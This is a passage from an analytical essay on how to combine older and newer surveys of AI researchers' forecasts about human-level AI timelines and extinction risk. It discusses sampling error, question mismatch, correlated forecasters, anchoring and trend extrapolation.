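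For a share near 50%, a random sample of 103 people has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points. Even if Cybernews had copied a question from ESPAI, the share giving a certain answer would have had to change by about 18 points since December 2024 for us to have a 95% chance of detecting the change. On the log-odds scale, *s²* is about 0.04 for a sample of this size, close to that of the small poll in the example, and about 0.003 for the 1,489 people who answered ESPAI's extinction questions.

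The house effect is harder to estimate. Cybernews had a much looser rule than ESPAI for who could take part. It accepted people who had published or contributed to papers on AI and machine learning, including preprints, which don't need a reviewer's approval. Of its respondents, 43.7% came from Europe, 26.2% from Asia and 21.4% from North America. We can't tell from one poll how much these differences affected its results.

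The bigger obstacle is that the surveys asked different questions, so comparing their answers is not a sound way to tell whether concern has changed. According to Alliancy, more than four in ten of the 103 respondents gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century. In ESPAI's 2024 round, 51% gave at least 10% to an extinction-level outcome, which would suggest that concern has fallen. But 54.9% of the same 103 people want to slow or suspend development, while 34% preferred slower progress in ESPAI, which would suggest that concern has risen sharply. "Catastrophe" can cover outcomes far less severe than extinction, which should raise the answers, but "this century" sets a deadline that ESPAI's general question doesn't have, which should lower them.

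The dates have the same problem. About 47% of respondents said artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists already or will within two years, and another 19.4% chose three to five years. The median answer therefore falls between 2029 and 2031, more than ten years before ESPAI's 2042. But Cybernews's definition of AGI is much easier to meet than that of HLMI, and ESPAI's method can't represent the view that AGI already exists, which 22.3% of Cybernews's respondents held.

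The weighting formula assumes that both surveys measure the same thing. When they don't, an analyst can increase *h²* to allow for the unknown conversion between them. For Cybernews and ESPAI, *h²* would have to be so large that the new Cybernews poll would hardly affect the result. The poll is still useful and current on the questions it did cover. For example, 52.4% thought that AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19.4% were sure that present methods are enough. The poll would be much more informative if Cybernews repeated it in a year, or included one of ESPAI's questions word for word so that analysts could link the two surveys.

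### When the question is what will happen

So far the aim has been to estimate what researchers think. But a government preparing for advanced AI uses their opinions as evidence about AI itself, and there is a strong argument for giving the old survey no weight for that purpose.

Suppose a well-informed researcher gave a 20% chance in 2022 that HLMI would exist by 2040. In 2023 she saw evidence that was four times as likely if HLMI would arrive by 2040 as if it wouldn't. Her odds rose from 1:4 to 1:1, so she now says 50%. The 50% already includes everything behind the 20%, so averaging the two would discount the new evidence just because she once lacked it. The average, 35%, is what she would have said if that evidence had been only about half as strong.

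In general, if people remember what they knew before and interpret the new evidence correctly, then

*P(outcome | new view, old view) = P(outcome | new view)*

Weather forecasts for Saturday work the same way. Once Friday's forecast is out, Monday's has nothing to add.

This doesn't contradict the pooling model. When the new survey is small or biased, combining it with the old one can give the best estimate of what researchers think now. But once we know what they think now, we shouldn't also adjust the forecast toward their former opinions.

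The argument is weaker for ESPAI than for a panel, because each round reaches different people. Many respondents are new to the field and may never have learned things that researchers knew in 2016. The sample also loses information when researchers at the leading companies stop publishing. But what those researchers knew in 2016 would be little help in judging the systems of 2026, so this is a modest reason to keep consulting old answers.

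### Copying, overreaction and anchoring

The argument also fails if people form their new views badly. Researchers may copy one another. If the errors of *n* forecasters have a correlation of *ρ*, their average is only as accurate as that of

*n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]*

independent people. With 1,000 forecasters and a correlation of 0.1, that is about ten people. If public debate raised the correlation to 0.3, it would fall to about three. A survey from before the debate could then contain independent judgments that have since disappeared, and it would deserve some weight despite missing the later evidence.

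When experts copy one another, their answers should usually move closer together, and ESPAI's answers on extinction haven't. The middle half of answers spanned 19 percentage points in both 2022 and 2023, and 24 in 2024. Experts may still be copying others within rival camps, which could leave the overall spread as wide as before.

People may also overreact to news. If a fraction *λ* of each change is usually an overreaction, the best estimate lies partway back towards the old view:

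*best estimate = new − λ × (new − old)*

When the date moved from 2060 to 2047 after ChatGPT, *λ* = 0.2 would have put the best estimate at about 2050. But in the next round the date moved another five years earlier, to 2042, and experts have since underestimated progress on several benchmarks. If researchers react too slowly, *λ* is negative and the best estimate lies beyond the new answer. The evidence on timelines weakly suggests that they do, so overreaction isn't a good reason to average 2042 with older dates. For extinction, there are no outcomes that could show whether people overreact.

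Anchoring on published figures would have a stranger effect. Suppose respondents have read about the last survey, and each answer is a mixture of the person's own belief and the published number, with a share *a* for the published number. To recover the belief, an analyst has to take the old figure out:

*own belief = (new − a × old) / (1 − a)*

If *a* were 0.3, the mean extinction estimates of 16.2% and 18.3% would imply an average belief of 19.2% in 2024, a rise of 3.0 points since 2023 instead of 2.1. The old survey would be informative, but its weight should be negative, so averaging it with the new one would increase the error.

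Language models' answers show what heavy dependence on published material might look like. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or similar sources. The standard deviation of their estimates was 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23 for the researchers who answered the same question. Estimates from the newer half of the models varied even less than those from the older half, but weren't higher. The study suggests that they may vary less because newer models share more training data, including published estimates.

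The models' median of 10% matches the ESPAI median from December 2024, but the older half of the models can't have copied that figure, because they came out by early March 2026, six months before AI Impacts published it. Their answers may blend many published numbers, or training may have taught them to give moderate answers.

The researchers' answers are so widely spread that most of them can't be repeating one published number. Weaker anchoring is still possible, since the 2023 invitation linked to earlier surveys. AI Impacts could test for it by showing the previous median to a random half of respondents. If that half answered closer to the old figure, the difference between the halves would show roughly how much people anchor on it.

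### Whether to extend the trend

The HLMI date has moved earlier in every round, but projecting that trend to the present gives a result that depends almost entirely on the starting point. The average pace since 2016 would move the date from 2042 in December 2024 to about 2037 now. The pace since October 2023 would move it to about 2033, and the pace since the summer of 2022 to 2027.

Extending the line also gives an implausible result. If the forecast date keeps moving at the pace of the last two rounds, researchers will say in 2028 that there is a 50% chance HLMI already exists. Rational forecasters who could foresee that would already be giving a date of about 2028. Three moves in the same direction aren't strong evidence of a foreseeable trend, since a random walk would produce them one time in four.

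Election analysts have had a similar dispute. Washington Monthly's *A Non-Random Walk Down Campaign Street* (2012) quotes Nate Silver's view that polls are about equally likely to move in either direction, regardless of how they moved before. The article replies that conditions outside the polls often show where they will end up. Michael Dukakis led the 1988 presidential race by ten points at one stage but lost by almost eight. The reason to expect a change came from those outside conditions, since the polls had recently been moving in his favor.

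For AI, the equivalent is to ask what respondents would have learned since they answered. Since December 2024, AI has matched the best students at competition mathematics, which the 2016 respondents hadn't expected until about 2050, and has beaten experts' forecasts on several benchmarks. Most researchers have presumably heard at least some of this. If AI Impacts asked them today, they would probably give an earlier date than 2042, so the average drift since that round is probably not zero. An analyst could adjust the old result by a best guess at the drift before applying the weights, though no survey shows how large that adjustment should be. Someone who wants to predict AI itself, rather than expert opinion, can skip this step and use the new evidence directly.

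### What old surveys are still good for

An old survey is the only possible baseline for measuring change. Müller and Bostrom hoped to repeat their questionnaire, and they published its wording and how they chose each group. Asking today's 100 most-cited AI authors the same questions would show how opinion in that group has changed since 2013 much better than any comparison with ESPAI would.

People can also now check the older survey's answers against what has happened since. Respondents could choose several research approaches that might contribute most to human-level AI. Cognitive science came first with 47.9%, while artificial neural networks, the basis of today's leading systems, got 39.6% and large datasets got 35.5%. Human-level AI as defined in the survey may still need other ideas, but most of these experts didn't foresee which approach would drive the next decade. Some newer forecasts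 can be checked soon. Grace and colleagues report that the 2023 respondents gave several tasks at least an even chance of being feasible by 2028, including building a payment processing site and fine-tuning a language model.

Comparing an older survey with a newer one on the same terms requires the old questions and preferably the old raw data. AI Impacts says its 2023 survey had "mostly identical questions" to the 2022 one, and it has released the anonymized answers. Adamczewski's code is also public, so an analyst can apply a new way of fitting or combining forecasts to both old and new answers. Nobody can do that with Michie's 1972 poll, because he reported it in a few sentences and a graph with five points.
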